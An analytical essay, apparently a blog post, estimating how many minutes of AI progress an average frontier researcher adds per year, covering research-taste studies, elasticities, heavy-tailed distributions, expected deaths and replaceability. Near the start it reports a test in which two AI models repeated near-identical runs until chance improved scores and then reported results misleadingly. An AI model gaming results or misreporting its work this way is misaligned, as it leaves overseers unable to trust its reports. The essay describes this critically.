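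A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* thought neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. Another pointed out that the models had no discussion before they answered. Before their own discussions, and without filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Some had only six months' experience, and the proposals may have been hard to tell apart because they all came from the same AI system. Still, if experts disagree this much, a company may struggle to identify the people with the best taste.

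Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of the whole research process. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the paper's gains, after allowing for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then reported the results in a misleading way. A person would therefore have to check all of the models' work. The test used only one paper, and its idea may have been unusually hard to find.

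In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents complete 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They fail at three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. Top researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, which would come to almost $6 million over 250 working days, several times what an ordinary colleague earns. The company presumably trusts the judgment of anyone it lets spend this much, but the spending doesn't show how much useful research it produces.

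AI has begun to remove the advantage of researchers who are good at designing experiments for problems someone else has set. Those who choose good problems still have their advantage, and agents let them pursue more of those problems at once. For now, this makes the few people who set a company's direction more important and many of their colleagues less so. New recruits are more likely to work on assigned problems than to choose their own, and AI is catching up fastest at that kind of work.

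This could soon change, because the weak results for judging AI safety proposals and inventing a training method came from models older than Opus 5.5, which did so well at designing experiments. In political science, though, even the newest models mostly failed to choose better questions. If the ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to design experiments has since December 2025, the taste of a researcher who joins a company now may not make a difference for long.

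## An estimate of how much the average researcher speeds AI progress

No frontier company has published a measurement of how much one researcher speeds up AI progress, but a rough estimate for the average researcher needs only three inputs. The values below are illustrative round numbers in or near the published ranges.

AI improves because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that use it more efficiently. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and experiments, which also use computing power. The *elasticity* of algorithmic progress to research labour, ε, is the percentage by which that progress speeds up when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent.

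Let *s* be the share of AI progress due to algorithms, and *N* the number of researchers. One more average researcher increases the labour by 1/*N*. That speeds up algorithmic progress by ε/*N* and AI progress as a whole by *s* × ε/*N*. Over a year, this person therefore adds

*s* × ε / *N* years of progress.

With *s* = 0.5, ε = 0.6 and *N* = 5,000, the result is 0.00006 years, so at the end of the year AI is about 32 minutes ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

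With *N* = 10,000, the formula gives 16 minutes a year, or 2.6 hours over ten years. The commenter who called one PhD candidate's effect "about zero" implied a similar figure of two to four hours each for 10,000 researchers over ten years. The agreement is weak support because the commenter was also guessing and reasoned in much the same way.

### The share due to algorithms and the number of researchers

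Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that software accounts for 46 percent of AI progress, with a range from 31 to 71 percent. Progress is measured as growth in the length of task that AI models can complete half the time. The computing power behind frontier models grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have the same effect as a further 3.6-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, algorithms contribute 1.27 of the total 2.77, or 46 percent. Two other methods give 40 and 52 percent.

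The contributions of research and computing power are hard to separate. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes that help larger models more. If computing power stopped growing, the same researchers would probably add less.

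The number of researchers is also uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says only that frontier companies employ "thousands". A forum commenter put the total staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at about 13,000, but many of them do other work. The number of researchers is rising fast. Tadepalli assumes research labour grows about 2.4-fold a year, which would turn 5,000 researchers into almost 12,000 within a year and cut the average researcher's effect from 32 minutes to 13.

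### How strongly progress responds to researchers

The elasticity is harder to estimate than the other two inputs, and most estimates of it start from what companies spend. Suppose a company spends $1 million on researchers for every $2 million on computing power. One percent more researchers then costs $10,000, and 1 percent more computing power costs $20,000. If the company has divided its budget well, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whether it goes to researchers or computing power, so the extra computing power must add twice as much research as the extra researchers. If doubling both inputs would double the research, the two elasticities add up to one, so the elasticity is 1/3 for researchers and 2/3 for computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows in general that each input's elasticity equals its share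 of spending.

They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024, which gives labour a share of 0.41, though the salaries probably include people outside research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 percent of all American spending on research and development, but most of that research needs far less computing power than AI does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on computing power alone, partly to keep the mathematics simple. In that model, the elasticity to labour is zero, so one researcher has no effect.

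Spending shares show how much research effort rises with labour, but progress may rise less than effort. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second copy of the same discovery is worthless, so extra researchers help only if they can divide up the work. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement. If doubling all the research effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, the elasticity of 0.41 falls to about 0.28.

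Chan and colleagues use a much higher value, 1.4, which they get by averaging estimates from three areas of AI research. But their model leaves out limits on computing power, and the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from the additional computing power.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their illustrative values:

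| Input changed | Progress added per year of work |
|---|---|
| None | 32 minutes |
| Share due to algorithms 0.31 | 20 minutes |
| Share due to algorithms 0.71 | 45 minutes |
| Elasticity 0 | None |
| Elasticity 1/3 | 18 minutes |
| Elasticity 0.7 | 37 minutes |
| Elasticity 1.4 | 74 minutes |
| 2,000 researchers | 79 minutes |
| 10,000 researchers | 16 minutes |
| 25,000 researchers | 6 minutes |

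With all three inputs set to the values that give the highest result, the average researcher speeds AI progress by a little over four hours a year. With all three set to give the lowest result, except for an elasticity of a third instead of zero, the figure is two minutes. The illustrative estimate of 32 minutes may be too high, because its elasticity of 0.6 is higher than the evidence from AI companies' spending suggests.

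### Whether computing power can replace researchers

Economists also disagree about how easily one input can make up for a lack of the other. They measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is different from the elasticity in the formula. A common model of research effort is

[γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where *K* is computing power, *L* is labour and γ sets their relative importance. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can compensate for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds research back, and at zero an extra researcher without extra computing power adds nothing.

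Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that time, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58, which means the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other.

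But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments can hardly substitute for each other.

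They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and don't claim to know which model is right. They had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. This is a serious problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The one-third figure came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 percent of the computing power for research and development, and final training runs only 10 percent.

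Other researchers have borrowed values from elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, knew of no good estimate for AI research. As an example, it gave 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for the related question of how well one research task can substitute for another, and notes that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67.

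In a forum debate about Forethought's essay, a commenter argued that history rules out the possibility that computing power and research labour are poor substitutes for each other. Computing power for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, researchers would now be so scarce relative to chips that more chips would be nearly useless, yet companies keep buying them. The essay's author accepted this argument for raw computing power, but replied that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has probably not grown at all.

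The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times as slowly and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median employee. If labour and large experiments can hardly substitute for each other, this company would have no use for more computing power. That seems wrong, since it could at least run automated searches for better designs. The essay's author thought this was probably the best argument against the model, but not a decisive one.

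The dispute matters most when labour changes a great deal, as it would if AI systems took over much of the research. Suppose both inputs have an elasticity of 0.5 today and research labour rises tenfold while computing power stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort | Elasticity to labour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much | 0.50 |
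| 0.7 | 2.4 times as much | 0.27 |

One person is only 0.02 percent of a workforce of 5,000, and the three models give nearly the same answer for so small a change. σ therefore has little effect on the estimate of what a researcher adds today, unless it is close to zero. It matters more for predicting whether human researchers will still be important once AI does most of the work. Companies currently pay high prices for both researchers and chips, which suggests that adding either one helps even without more of the other, although the staff Forethought interviewed saw computing power for experiments as the main constraint.

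### From minutes to expected deaths

Suppose that each year by which powerful AI arrives earlier raises the chance that it kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point. If it arrives a year earlier, that adds 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths, and if it arrives 32 minutes earlier, that adds about 4,800.

Suppose instead that AI brings no such risk and prevents a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million yearly deaths. Arriving a year earlier would then save 6 million lives, and arriving 32 minutes earlier would save about 360.

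The figure of 4,800 deaths is an expected value. On these assumptions, the researcher's year of work raises the chance of extinction by about one in 1.7 million, and multiplying that by 8 billion lives gives roughly 4,800, even though the work will almost certainly kill no one. By the same arithmetic, a safety researcher who lowered the risk by the same amount would save 4,800 lives in expectation.

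This small probability is one researcher's share of a much larger risk. The shares of 5,000 researchers add up to 0.3 percentage points for each year they work, or 24 million expected deaths. It is reasonable to be suspicious of conclusions that depend on such small probabilities, but if the total matters, the shares that make it up seem to matter too.

The assumed percentage point is a better reason to doubt the estimate, because nobody has measured it. If the true figure is a tenth as large, the number of deaths falls by the same proportion.

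The assumption also determines whether the researcher does harm at all. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, getting it a year earlier does more good than harm unless that adds more than 0.075 percentage points to the risk. If it would prevent nearly all deaths, the threshold is 0.75 points. And if faster progress makes the world safer, for instance because a careful company gets to powerful AI first, the 4,800 deaths could instead be lives saved. With the earlier example's 70% chance of harm and 30% chance of benefit, the expected net figure is 1,920 deaths. These figures leave out future generations.

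### How many departures would halve progress

Coelho asked a related question in *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of forum comments. If someone could choose which technical researchers quit, and companies could hire replacements immediately, how many of the best would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI progress over the next year?

One respondent gave a 75 percent chance that the answer was between 25 and 1,000, with most of that probability between 25 and 250. They began by admitting that they had no relevant knowledge and were poorly calibrated. They left out China and doubled the combined staff of the three big American companies to allow for growth, which gave 25,000. They then guessed that the top 1 to 10 percent contribute far more than everyone else, and that losing the top 100 people might be enough. Part of their evidence was that about half the people who wrote the 2017 paper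 introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have Wikipedia pages.

The formula gives a very different answer for average researchers. If 1,000 of 5,000 researchers left, algorithmic progress would run at 0.8^0.6 = 87 percent of its former speed, and overall AI progress would slow by 6 percent. If nine in ten left, the overall slowdown would be 37 percent. Chan and colleagues similarly expect progress would "slow dramatically" with only a tenth of today's researchers.

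The best researchers surely add more than the average, but the forum estimate requires an extreme gap between them. If algorithms account for half of progress, halving the total would mean stopping all algorithmic progress, even though thousands of researchers would still be working. If 250 people left, each would have to account for 17.5 hours of progress a year, 33 times the average. The range of 25 to 1,000 is one person's intuition and deserves almost no weight.

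### Effects outside the formula

The estimate also assumes that 32 minutes of progress this year will make powerful AI arrive 32 minutes earlier, whenever that is. But new ideas change how easy the next ones are to find. In Tadepalli's model, the level of technology depends on all the research done so far, after allowing for duplication. If the field doubles its research every year, then in three years it will do in four minutes what takes 32 minutes now. A year of work today would therefore bring AI forward by only four minutes, and the 4,800 expected deaths would fall to 600. Some discoveries make later ones easier by opening up new lines of research. But Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to computer chips, keeping up steady progress has taken more and more research.

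AI that speeds up its own development makes a head start last longer. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That comes to 9 percent per point, and the engineers were probably overestimating. METR (2026), two of whose researchers worked on the paper, calls these calculations "very loose".

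Tadepalli is less confident that AI is below the threshold. AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Once progress became self-sustaining, a head start would stop shrinking, and everything afterwards would come earlier by the same amount.

Money creates another loop. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips and data, which lead to even better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms. Still, a researcher whose work makes a product much more popular could speed up AI by more than the formula's estimate, even if the work contains no new scientific idea.

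The formula also treats all the frontier companies as one team. If the companies keep their methods secret, a researcher speeds up only their own employer, where they might be one of 1,000 researchers instead of one of 5,000. The employer then gains 158 minutes a year. But the first powerful AI arrives sooner only if that company builds it. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected effect is again 32 minutes. When ideas leak, rivals speed up too. Rivals may also respond to a competitor's progress by spending more or taking less care, which could make the researcher's effect on the race larger than their research contribution alone.

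## Whether the typical case understates the expected harm

The figure of 32 minutes a year is an average over all frontier researchers. The gap between this average and the typical researcher's effect depends on how unequal researchers' effects are, and the larger the gap, the more the typical case understates the expected harm.

### From the average to the median

Suppose that researchers' effects follow a lognormal curve, and let its spread *s* be the standard deviation of their logarithm. Each standard deviation up multiplies a researcher's effect by *e*^*s*, and each one down divides it by the same number. If *s* is 1, someone one step above the median adds 1.7 medians more than the median researcher, while someone one step below adds only 0.6 of a median less. The gains above the middle outweigh the losses below it, which pulls up the average:

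mean / median = *e*^(*s*²/2).

The table keeps the average at 32 minutes a year and varies the spread:

| | *s* = 0.44 | *s* = 0.87 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean divided by median | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Median researcher adds | 29 minutes | 22 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99th percentile adds | 79 minutes | 2.7 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 99.9th percentile adds | 110 minutes | 5.3 hours | 17.6 hours |
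| Top 1% account for | 3% of the total | 7% | 20% |

The lowest spread comes from the AI Futures Project's guess about research taste, if someone with 3.7 times the median's taste is three standard deviations above the median. The middle spread fits citations to physicists with long careers. The highest spread is close to the skew in citations to papers in *Nature*. It gives the top tenth of authors 59 percent of the total and the top 1 percent 20 percent, while Daniel and Todd report 51 and 26 percent.

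By their figures, the top tenth of earners receive 22 percent of all income in Sweden and 51 percent in South Africa. Under the lowest spread, the top tenth of frontier researchers would account for 20 percent of the total effect, so the effect would be distributed about as equally as income in Sweden. Under the highest spread, it would be distributed more unequally than income in South Africa.

The 32-minute average comes from dividing up the whole field's progress, so it already includes the most productive researchers, and a wider spread doesn't raise it. People who start from the researchers they know do need to adjust their estimate upward, because they probably don't know any of the most productive ones. With *s* = 1.5, the top 1 percent account for a fifth of the total, but someone who knows ten randomly chosen frontier researchers has a 90 percent chance of knowing nobody in that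 group.

If the average researcher's year of work causes 4,800 expected deaths, the median researcher's year causes about 4,400 with *s* = 0.44 and 1,600 with *s* = 1.5. A candidate who used the median would underestimate the average by about a tenth in the first case and two thirds in the second.

### Power laws and infinite averages

A Pareto distribution, the standard form of a power law, has a heavier tail than any lognormal. The share of researchers whose effect exceeds *x* is (*x*₀/*x*)^*a*, where *x*₀ is the smallest effect anyone has. A lower *a* means more inequality. When *a* is above 1,

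mean / median = *a* / [(*a* − 1) × 2^(1/*a*)].

This ratio is 1.4 when *a* is 2, 3.1 when *a* is 1.22 and 5.9 when *a* is 1.1. When *a* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Lotka's rule for chemists' papers, under which the number of authors with a given output is inversely proportional to the square of that output, corresponds to *a* = 1.

With *a* = 1.22, a Pareto distribution has the same average and nearly the same median as the lognormal with *s* = 1.5, but the two differ in extreme cases. A one-in-5,000 researcher, roughly the best in the assumed field, adds 1.4 days a year under the lognormal and a little over 4 under the Pareto. A one-in-a-million researcher adds 9 days a year under the lognormal and 327 under the Pareto.

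Citation data give only limited support for the Pareto distribution. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* describes a large citation analysis in which a pure power law was the single best fit only in physics and astronomy. In every other discipline, either several heavy-tailed curves fitted about equally well or the data ruled out a power law.

Real effects also have limits. A researcher can bring an idea forward by no more than the extra time somebody else would have needed to find it, and nobody can raise the chance of extinction above 100 percent. These limits keep the mean finite but do not bring it close to the median. If *a* is 1 and the largest possible effect is 1,000 times the smallest, the mean is 3.5 times the median. If the largest is a million times the smallest, the mean is 6.9 times the median. Daniel and Todd note that mathematicians would not call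 a distribution with a maximum heavy-tailed, but that it can behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters in practice.

The choice of curve depends partly on method as well as evidence. Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty* examines a similar dispute among economists about which probability distribution to use for climate catastrophes. Nordhaus and Weitzman, the main figures in that dispute, disagree less about the evidence than about how economists should do this kind of work. Anyone estimating the effect of a one-in-a-million AI researcher faces the same problem, since no field has enough people to check the estimate.

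### Which spread fits frontier research

The argument against relying on the typical case is much stronger if *s* is 1.5 than if it is 0.44. Nobody has measured *s*, and there are reasonable arguments for both values.

One argument for a narrow spread is that citations reflect luck as well as ability. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists, the 99.9th percentile is 14 times the median for career citations but only 4.1 times the median for *Q*, the part that belongs to the scientist. That implies a spread of about 0.46, almost the same as for research taste. The small survey behind *Takeoff Forecast* put the best person at a company at 6.25 times the median, which would imply a spread of about 0.6 if the best person is one in 1,000.

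Hiring may also narrow the spread. Suppose that everyone who could do AI research follows a lognormal curve with *s* = 1.5, and that frontier companies hire exactly the top 1 percent. Among those hired, the mean would be only 1.3 times the median, because the cutoff removes everyone below it and the curve falls quickly above it. With a Pareto distribution, hiring would not change the ratio, because the tail has the same shape above any cutoff. Companies can't identify the top 1 percent that precisely, so the real effect must be weaker.

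Famous examples can make a spread look wider than it is. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* makes this point about charities. People search for the most effective projects and abandon the failures, so effectiveness can have a fat tail among the projects they notice even if it doesn't across the full set. Anyone who judges AI researchers by the inventors of the transformer or Muon makes a similar selection.

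The main argument for a wide spread is that a researcher's effect depends on more than taste. Some people control far more computing power than others, or set the direction for a whole team. If these advantages multiply the effect of taste and are independent of it, the squares of the spreads add. To get from 0.44 to 1.5, the other factors together must have a spread of √(1.5² − 0.44²), or 1.43. One researcher in ten would then need to have at least six times the median researcher's combined advantages. That doesn't seem far-fetched in a company where some people direct dozens of others and many direct nobody.

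Daniel and Todd also found that the most select groups tend to be the most unequal. Wealth, for example, is more concentrated among American billionaires than among Americans in general. They suggest this is because success has had more chance to build on itself in such groups, and because performance in them depends on more factors. They don't know how general the pattern is.

The narrow spread therefore describes differences in judgment reasonably well, but it is probably too low for differences in total effect. A spread of 1.5 is easier to believe for a whole company, including its research leaders, than for new recruits, who control little.

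Someone unsure whether the wide or the narrow spread is right should weight each by its probability rather than pick the more likely one. Todd, in 80,000 Hours' summary of the evidence, puts the rule as "Heavy tail + thin tail = heavy tail". A researcher at the 99.9th percentile adds 17.6 hours a year under the wide spread and 1.8 under the narrow one. The expected figure is 9.7 hours if the two are equally likely, and still 3.4 hours, nearly double the narrow figure, if the wide spread has only a 10 percent chance of being right. For a researcher known to be at the median, equal confidence in the two gives about 19 minutes, well short of the 32-minute average.

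### What a candidate knows about themselves

So far, the candidate could be anybody in the field, but a real candidate knows their own past work, the job on offer and the pay. Whether this evidence helps depends on where the heavy tail comes from.

Todd argues that a tail produced by luck doesn't matter much in practice. A lottery has a few huge prizes, but every ticket had the same chance of winning. This makes sense for a recruiter, who can't pick the winners in advance, but a candidate is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If luck alone decides who has a huge effect on AI, every candidate's expected effect is the average, however ordinary they are, and typical-case reasoning is wrong for all of them. If ability alone decides it and candidates know their own ability, the median researcher should expect only the median effect.

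Most cases lie somewhere between. Let ρ be the correlation between the evidence about a person and the logarithm of their eventual effect, and let *z* be how many standard deviations the evidence puts them above the middle. If both follow normal curves, their expected effect is

median × *e*^(ρ*sz*) × *e*^((1 − ρ²)*s*²/2).

The first exponential moves the estimate up or down according to the evidence. Because ρ is less than 1, the estimate moves less than the evidence alone would suggest, which is *regression to the mean*. The second exponential accounts for what the evidence leaves out. When ρ = 0, the formula gives the average across everyone.

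There is no good estimate of ρ for AI research. For ordinary jobs, Daniel and Todd cite a correlation of 0.58 between interviews and performance, from researchers at the optimistic end of the field. Two analyses of broadly the same data put the correlation for tests of mental ability at 0.51 and 0.22, because they corrected for errors in different ways. Predictions about scientists are also unreliable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* from each scientist's first 20 papers and used it to forecast the scientist's h-index. For about 40 percent of scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, the forecast was off by more than two standard deviations.

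With ρ = 0.5, the expected progress added per year of work is as follows:

| Where the evidence puts the candidate | *s* = 0.44 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the middle | 25 minutes | 11 minutes |
| In the middle | 31 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Two standard deviations above | 48 minutes | 107 minutes |

A junior engineer who will work on tasks that others choose might belong in the first row. If the spread is wide, their expected effect is about a third of the average, so someone who tells them they are unlikely to matter much is partly right. But their typical outcome is even lower, at about 5 minutes, so planning around it would understate their expected effect by a factor of 2.3, even after accounting for the evidence.

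A proven research leader belongs in the last row or above it. Their long record also makes the evidence more reliable. If that raises ρ to 0.8, the expected effect under the wide spread rises to 2.8 hours a year, about 15 times the junior engineer's. Under the narrow spread, it is one hour a year. The leader can't reasonably excuse joining a capabilities team by pointing out how little the median researcher adds.

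One celebrated result is weak evidence that a researcher will produce another, because luck matters so much to any single paper. In the physicists' model, a scientist with one paper that has three times the usual citations probably has a *Q* only about 1.2 times the median. A longer track record should move the estimate more. If 20 of the scientist's papers have a geometric mean of three times the usual citations, the best estimate of *Q* rises to about 2.5 times the median.

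Early evidence can still help a lot in predicting extreme success. According to a study Daniel and Todd cite, a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad is about 100 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as a PhD graduate from one of the ten best mathematics programmes. Most gold medallists never win one, but a candidate with a similar record has less reason than most to assume they are typical.

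An ordinary job offer shouldn't raise the estimate. The 5,000 researchers in the calculation all received offers too, so an offer shows that a candidate belongs in this group, but not that they are better than the others in it. Some terms of an offer are a reason to expect a larger effect, such as control over a large computing budget or pay far above what colleagues get.

But high pay is much weaker evidence of high productivity than it looks, because a small edge in productivity can earn an enormous premium. When several companies compete for the same person, the highest bid also tends to come from the one that overestimates them most. A candidate who receives a spectacular offer is probably well above the median, though probably not by as much as the company thinks.

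### Discounting rare outcomes

One objection is that this reasoning relies too much on speculative outcomes, which usually fail to happen. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* cites Peter Hurford's argument that speculative projects are unlikely to be effective, and concludes that even a deliberate search will rarely find anything orders of magnitude better than what people already know about. A sceptic could say the same about researchers who supposedly have hundreds of times the median researcher's effect.

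If a candidate leaves out every outcome in which they are among the top 0.1 percent of researchers, the expected effect with *s* = 1.5 falls from 32 minutes to 30. If they also leave out the rest of the top 1 percent, it falls to 25 minutes, which is still about 2.4 times the median. Most of the gap between the mean and the median therefore comes from researchers who are very good but below the top 1 percent, and a company with 1,000 researchers has many of them.

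The objection is stronger against the Pareto distribution. With *a* = 1.22, the top 1 percent account for 44 percent of the total, and the top one person in a million accounts for 8 percent. Someone who distrusts a Pareto tail can reasonably reject most of a correction that relies on it.

Another version of the objection is that very small probabilities shouldn't guide anyone's choices, even if the estimates are right. The chance that an average researcher's year of work makes the difference between survival and extinction was about one in 1.7 million. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) reviews ways of handling such cases and finds all of them controversial. It is hard to find a principle for dismissing long-shot efforts to protect the future that wouldn't also rule out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo thinks it naive to say that preventing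 extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

One in 1.7 million is nearly 600 million times larger than one in a quadrillion, and much closer to the odds that people take ordinary precautions against. Ignoring the larger probability also leads to strange results. Someone who disregards every probability below one in a million would ignore a single year at a frontier company but have to take a two-year contract seriously, because it raises the probability to about one in 830,000. A candidate could always stay below the threshold by deciding one year at a time.

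### Whether effects belong to individuals

*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (Weiler, 2024) questions whether it makes sense to assign outcomes to single people. The inventors of the polio vaccine depended on the people who distributed it, a public willing to take it, and everyone who had taught and supported them. If all these people share the credit, the inventors' part may not be so much larger than anyone else's. AI researchers likewise rely on the people who run the computers and on decades of earlier work.

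This is a fair criticism of adding up a person's achievements as if nobody else had contributed. It has less bearing on a job offer, because dividing credit and predicting the result of a choice are different calculations. Suppose an advance worth 30 hours needs all three of the people working on it. Dividing the credit equally gives each of them 10 hours. But if one of them had stayed away and nobody had taken their place, the world would have lost the whole 30 hours. The three counterfactual effects add up to 90 hours, so they can't serve as shares of credit, but each one still measures what depends on that person's decision.

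Weiler later moved partway towards this view. A commenter had asked about two otherwise similar donors, one giving $100,000 a year to effective charities and the other $1,000. Weiler agreed that the larger donor does 100 times as much good, and now tentatively accepts that counterfactual impact follows a power law for some kinds of decision.

Weiler still thinks that uncertainty makes candidates' *expected* impacts differ less than their actual impacts, and the formula for personal evidence supports this. With *s* = 1.5, a researcher at the 99th percentile has 33 times the median researcher's actual effect. But if the evidence has a correlation of only 0.5 with the result, a candidate whose evidence is at the 99th percentile should expect 5.7 times the effect expected by a candidate with median evidence.

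Another worry in the essay is that people who believe they could have an exceptional impact may neglect ordinary rules of honesty and cooperation, and may value others less. This is a good reason to be careful with the belief, although it doesn't show that the belief is false.

### Enormous harm and enormous good

A lognormal or Pareto curve has no negative values, so it can show how large an effect is but not whether it is good or bad. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often claim that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the reasons given for this apply to harm too, so there should also be projects that do orders of magnitude more damage than ordinary failures.

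Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a class of projects can do harm overall even if almost every project in it does good. One reason they give is that a project's effect depends on many quantities multiplied together, which can make a bad effect as extreme as a good one. Another is crowding out. If someone takes on an important task, a more competent person may decide that their own help is no longer needed. If the first person then fails, the loss is as large as the gain from success would have been.

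Joining a frontier company to make AI safer could be such a class. Suppose 100 people do so, and 99 of them each reduce the risk by one unit. The last finds a way to make models follow instructions much more reliably, which makes the models so profitable that rivals invest much more in the race, and the risk goes up by 200 units. The typical person in this group reduced the risk, but the group as a whole increased it by 101 units, so reasoning from the typical case would get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size.

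The typical case could just as easily understate the expected benefit of safety work, because someone talented enough to speed up AI a great deal might also make an exceptional contribution to safety. Human judgment still seems to matter in safety research, since AI models did worse than researchers in the *TASTE* test of safety proposals. Anthropic thinks future models could close the gap, partly because the best model's score rose from 60 to 69 percent when the two proposals in a pair answered different prompts.

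Suppose a job involves both capabilities and safety work, and an average person in it does *c* units of harm by speeding up AI and *b* units of good through safety. If someone's talent multiplies both by *k*, their net effect is *k*(*b* − *c*). A larger *k* makes the net effect bigger but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. However, talent for one kind of work may not carry over fully to the other, so a particular person could do net good in a job where the average person does net harm, or the reverse.

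The stakes are higher for someone choosing between a pure capabilities job and a pure safety job. The two differ by *k*(*b* + *c*), because taking the capabilities job means doing the harm, *c*, and giving up the good, *b*. If faster progress is beneficial, *c* is negative and the difference shrinks or reverses. In either case, the choice matters far more for an exceptional researcher than for the median one.

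## Whether it matters that someone else would take the job

The estimates so far assume that the job would stay unfilled if the researcher didn't take it. But a frontier company will usually hire someone else if a candidate turns it down, so the candidate's effect is only the difference between the two people's work.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates the *replaceability argument* with the example of Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the charity would otherwise hire someone who saves nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job.

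The same subtraction applies to harm. It removes the most harm when a company has other equally good candidates waiting and would immediately hire someone who cares less about safety. Accepting the offer then doesn't speed up AI at all, and it might make the company slightly more careful.

### The net effect of an average hire

Suppose the next candidate is 80 percent as productive as an average researcher and would otherwise work outside the field. The average researcher adds 32 minutes of progress a year and the replacement would add about 26, so accepting the job adds a net 6 minutes or so. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, as in the earlier example, the expected deaths from each year of work fall from 4,800 to 960.

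More generally, let *a* be what the newcomer adds in the job, *b* what the next candidate would add in it, and *c* what the next candidate adds to AI progress if they don't get it. If *q* is the probability that the company would give them the post after the newcomer declines, the net effect of accepting is

*a* − *q*(*b* − *c*).

With *a* = 32 and *b* = 25.6, and with *c* = 0 wherever the company would replace the newcomer, the results are as follows:

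| If the newcomer declines | Net effect of accepting, per year |
|---|---|
| The company hires the next candidate at once | 6 minutes |
| The company takes three months to hire the next candidate | 13 minutes in the first year |
| The company is equally likely to hire the next candidate or leave the post empty | 19 minutes |
| The company is short of talent and would have hired both | 32 minutes |

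Accepting the job can also slow AI progress, because companies sometimes reject the better candidate. If the next person would have been 10 percent more productive, accepting the job slows progress by about 3 minutes a year.

### The chain of vacancies

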